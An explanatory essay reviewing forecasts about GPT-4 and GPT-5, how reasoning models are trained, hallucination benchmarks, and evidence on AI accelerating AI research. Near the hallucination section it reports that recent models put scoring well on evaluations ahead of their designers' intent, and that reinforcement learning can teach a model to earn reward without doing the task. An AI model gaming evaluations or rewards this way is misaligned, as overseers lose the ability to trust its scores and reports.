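Marcus posted his forecast, *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*, on Christmas Day 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4. Communications of the ACM later republished the argument. He wrote that if GPT-4 had essentially the same design as GPT-3, it would still be unable to build internal models of how the world works. He made seven "dark predictions", including that GPT-4 would be reckless, hard to control and prone to "shake-your-head stupid errors" that nobody could fully predict. After the launch, he wrote that the problems of truthfulness and reliability remained unsolved. Before GPT-5 came out, Marcus republished the essay, replacing "GPT-4" with "GPT-5" and changing little else. He predicted that trustworthy AI would need "genuinely new architectures" built around explicit knowledge and models of the world.

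Gates told the German business newspaper Handelsblatt that he saw many reasons to believe that GPT technology had reached a plateau, according to The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4*. BizPac Review (2023) covered the interview on 1 November 2023. Gates knew that Altman and many good people at OpenAI disagreed, and he admitted that he could be wrong. He had ranked AI with the Internet that March, which is compatible with his forecast because a technology can keep spreading after it stops improving. He also expected accuracy to rise considerably within two to five years, according to Sumability's *Gates*, a short summary of the interview.

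At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Altman asked what it would mean if GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3, The Decoder reported. By March he was predicting an improvement of that size. *Sam Altman is over GPT-4* (Morris, 2024) quotes him as expecting that the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4 "will be the same that was between 4 and 3". Altman also said that GPT-4 "kind of sucks" compared with what OpenAI needed to build, and that people would soon look back on it as they then looked back on GPT-3.

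Caplan and Barnett wrote down exactly how to settle their bet on exam grades. Altman, Gates and Marcus set no such terms, so how accurate their forecasts were depends partly on the measure used.

### A year in which rivals caught up

The first evidence supported Gates's forecast. For about a year after GPT-4's release, time horizons hardly grew, even when Claude 3 Opus took the lead on Epoch AI's index. Other companies' models seemed to reach GPT-4's level and stop there.

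In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus looked back on 2024 and wrote that AI companies had very little "moat", or lasting advantage over competitors, and that most had lost money. He added that other companies had adopted the technology less than people expected and that GPT-5 had not been released.

Rivals catching up was weak evidence of a ceiling, because they can also catch up when the leader has not yet released its next model. In June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached roughly three times GPT-4's time horizon, so the plateau Gates described had lasted roughly eight months from his interview.

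### How reasoning models learn

A larger change came in September 2024 with o1-preview, the reasoning model that made the first real progress on the disguised block problems. Developers pretrain a reasoning model, as they did GPT-4, then add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with known results or coding tasks with tests.

The model writes several long attempts at each problem. The program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training software then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and the tokens in failed attempts less likely. In a simple version, the strength of the adjustment depends on this difference:

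advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for all attempts at the problem

Suppose the model gets two of eight attempts right. The average reward is 0.25, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failed one has an advantage of −0.25. Training therefore reinforces successes most strongly when they are rare.

Attempts in which the model tries several options and goes back after a mistake tend to succeed more often, so training makes those habits more common without anyone having to write out the correct reasoning. GPT-4 failed Bubeck's sum because it chose a digit before testing any. A reasoning model can test several digits in its working and answer with the one that fits.

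A persuasive mistake can score well under RLHF, which rewards answers that people are likely to prefer, but it gets no reward when a program checks the final answer.

The formula also shows why the new stage still depends on pretraining. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the pretrained model has to succeed sometimes before reinforcement learning can make it succeed often.

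By October 2025, every major general-purpose model had this kind of training, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They led the writing of an international report on AI safety and had to update it early because of the new models. In less than a year, the best score had risen from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, and from about 10% to about 25% on FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days. They wrote that these gains had come largely without larger training runs, but warned that progress was clearest where answers are easy to verify and that developers sometimes tune models to a benchmark in ways that help little elsewhere.

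### Why GPT-5 felt like a small step

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Altman called it a "major upgrade" and a significant step towards AGI, but outside experts were unimpressed. In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, Krietzberg quotes John Licato, a computer scientist at the University of South Florida, as saying that it should have been called GPT-4.2. He expected the model to be better than its predecessors, but by less than its "big version number" had led people to hope. David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology thought that improvements were slowing and were less dramatic than in the first few releases.

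The measurements do not support Bader. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was somewhat smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 by METR's original time horizons, but much larger by the newer figures. Altman's forecast was about right on this measure, or even too cautious.

The best explanation for the disappointment is that people had already seen most of the improvement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5. Krietzberg described these as incremental updates that apparently had not deserved the name GPT-5. Bengio and colleagues cite a horizon of about 40 minutes for the best systems in January 2025. By METR's original figures, about 60% of the doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had therefore happened before 2025. In August, GPT-5 seemed a much smaller step to people who had used each new model than to people who had not tried one since using GPT-4 in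 2023.

Altman had another advantage as a forecaster, because he could decide which model to call GPT-5. If a new model wasn't good enough, OpenAI could give it another name and keep working. The time between models is a better test of his forecast. OpenAI took a few months less to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so he did not get a larger gain simply by waiting longer.

Licato thought this was how science normally works, with researchers making minor changes until there are enough to call a major release. But the Japanese technology editor 一色 wrote in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that people who know a technology's history tend to see each advance as an extension of existing work, and may recognise a turning point only later. The editor had made this mistake with ChatGPT, which at first seemed overhyped.

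### What the new method means for the critics of scaling

Reasoning models raise the question of whether scale alone could have produced the same progress. Marcus had predicted since 2022 that gains from scale would run out. In his review of 2024, he wrote that comments from industry insiders that November and December appeared to confirm this. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, also expected diminishing returns, according to a Vox article that Portside republished. Both men thought that hallucination and trouble with logic persisted as models grew.

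On the other side, Astral Codex Ten pointed out in 2022 that people had expected scaling to fail for about ten years, but it had kept working.

Epoch AI's index gives some support to both. Since September 2024, models without reasoning training have improved about a quarter more slowly than the best models did before April 2024, so progress without that training slowed but did not stop. The comparison may understate what scaling could have achieved, because companies had moved much of their effort to reasoning models.

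Pretraining has also continued to improve. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of how the perplexity of its pretrained models had changed over time, as Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reported. Perplexity is another way to express the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 7 means that the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens. OpenAI's record shows that perplexity kept falling, although better data and methods can lower it, as can greater scale.

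Gates was wrong if he meant that language models in general had stopped improving. He was closer to right if he meant models trained only the way GPT-4 was, but even those kept improving.

Marcus was partly right that more scale would not be enough, since the largest gains needed a new stage of training. But he was wrong about what had to change, because reasoning models are still neural networks that predict one token at a time, without the explicit store of knowledge he thought necessary. Supporters of scaling can also argue that developers are still scaling, now with a second stage of training. Altman said at GPT-5's launch that he saw "orders of magnitude more gains" ahead from more computing power, better data and better training environments. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to count the new stage as scaling.

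### Proofs and guesses

In 2023, Marcus complained that nobody could rely on GPT-4 to guide scientific discovery. That same year, Bubeck named the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as the kind of problem that GPT-4 could not solve but a future model might. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls it perhaps the most important unresolved problem in mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge, one of the company's mathematicians, proved it, so AI has now passed the strictest test Bubeck proposed.

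The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It was originally 17.4 million lines long, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

This is decisive evidence that language models can contribute to discovery, but much weaker evidence about their reliability. Lean rejects any faulty step, so a model can fail repeatedly and still finish with a correct proof. If each independent attempt at a step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being valid, 5,000 attempts will produce at least one valid step 99% of the time. A patient who asks a model about a drug has no such checker and may see only its first answer.

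Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measured how models behave without a checker. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark asks factual questions and lets a model decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed instead of declining when it could not answer correctly. The table gives the rates from October and November 2026. The last two columns show what each rate would mean if the model knew the answers to 60 of 100 questions.

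| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of answers given that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 24 | 28% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 | 25% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4 | 7% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 | 3% |

In reality, the models do not answer the same number of questions correctly, which affects how many mistakes a user sees. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest makes about six mistakes. One that answers only 40 correctly and gives wrong answers to 11% of the rest makes about seven.

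GPT-6.2 Astra's rate supports Marcus's forecast. More than three years after GPT-4, one of the world's strongest models still guessed at more than half of the facts it did not know, so greater ability had not made it reliable. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, judged it more intelligent but less useful in many ways.

Argon's rate is evidence against a stronger version of his claim, which is that language models cannot avoid this problem without a new architecture. Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google reported a drop of more than two thirds in hallucination rates. A low rate is less useful if the model also declines questions it could have answered, and a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%. Even so, the gap between 4% and 59% is too wide for the hallucination rate to be a fixed property of the technology.

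Different rewards in training could produce such a gap. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, guessing never costs anything, so the model has no reason to admit ignorance. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *k* points and declining costs nothing. A model that is right with probability *p* then gains by answering only if

*p* > *k* ÷ (1 + *k*)

A model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure if a wrong answer loses one point, and more than 75% sure if it loses three. The companies have not published enough to show whether such penalties explain their results. If the penalties do, that would fit Marcus's view that scale will not fix the problem, but undermine his view that only a new architecture could.

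Two years after ChatGPT came out, Marcus judged that little had changed. He wrote that the field was still "wishing and hoping" on factuality and reliability, according to Mind Matters. By late 2026, that was a fair description of some leading models but not others.

Marcus had also predicted that GPT-4 would be reckless and hard to control. Mother Jones reports that recent models have tended to put scoring well on evaluations ahead of what their designers wanted. Marcus blamed recklessness on a poor understanding of the world. Reinforcement learning may be another cause, because a capable model can learn to earn the reward without doing the intended task.

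### Whether AI is now accelerating its own progress

Experts argued in 2023 over whether GPT-4 was far above the trend in AI progress, but by late 2026 they were arguing over whether that trend was getting steeper because AI was doing part of the research.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. The Russian news article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the evidence, which included a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code. The share of code changes that staff handed over entirely to an AI agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, so people still had to work on the other roughly 88%. People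 also chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs had failed.

Google DeepMind tracks its models' progress with an index built from 92 tests. The index had been rising by 0.091 points a month, and after 1 April 2026 it rose by 0.118 a month. That is 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only about six months of new data, the statistical test could easily have missed a moderate acceleration. A 30% acceleration matches the bottom of the range that METR considered plausible for Anthropic. Google DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing power.

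METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, after four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. The result depends on which models they counted. Mowshowitz acknowledged that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with no lasting change of pace. The faster trend was much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models were included.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts five days later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration to estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

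All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development much.

The group used several methods. In one, it extended the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line, with no further acceleration, and still reached the milestone in 2027. In another, it extended the speed-up that staff say they get from AI, which gave a date of mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to scenarios that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. These dates agree fairly well, but several rely on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic, so they don't independently confirm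 one another.

The group has changed its mind several times, as its own updates and 一色's account of the December 2025 version show:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI that can do nearly all programming | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| April 2026, by Daniel Kokotajlo | AI that can do nearly all programming | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026, by Daniel Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 |
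| November 2026, by all the authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The December forecast was about four years later than the original, partly because the new model allowed for shortages of electricity and chips. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's date for AI programming forward from late 2029. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly moved. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but dates that move by years within months are very uncertain.

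Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic study, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She also thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic had told investors only that it might meet the threshold soon.

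The weakest point in this case is that outsiders cannot see the most important evidence. Anthropic removed it from METR's report, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it could have helped competitors. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Cotra called for far more concrete evidence. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI published richer data later that month and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure, although many of its staff were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day.

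Faster progress can also have other causes. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending on computing power and other inputs. His own objection is about what the tests measure. By his adjusted figures, AI handled real work tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, while estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Outsiders need much longer than experts for the same task, as METR had found with its own code, so a difference in expertise could explain much of this gap, but probably not all of it.

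At Google's conference in May 2026, Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, said that the world was in the "foothills of the singularity", meaning the start of an era of AGI. Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* described even seemingly incremental features as signs of a steady advance in what AI can do. In late November, Hassabis's successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Google's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). That is hard to reconcile with the company's October report, unless the effect grew quickly in the weeks between. The report is the better evidence for the period it covers, because it contains measurements and Kavukcuoglu was also promoting new products.

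Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, falls between the two camps. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Unlike Altman, Gates and Marcus, the AI Futures Project has named both a milestone and a year. If no one slows development, its forecast can be checked within thirteen months.
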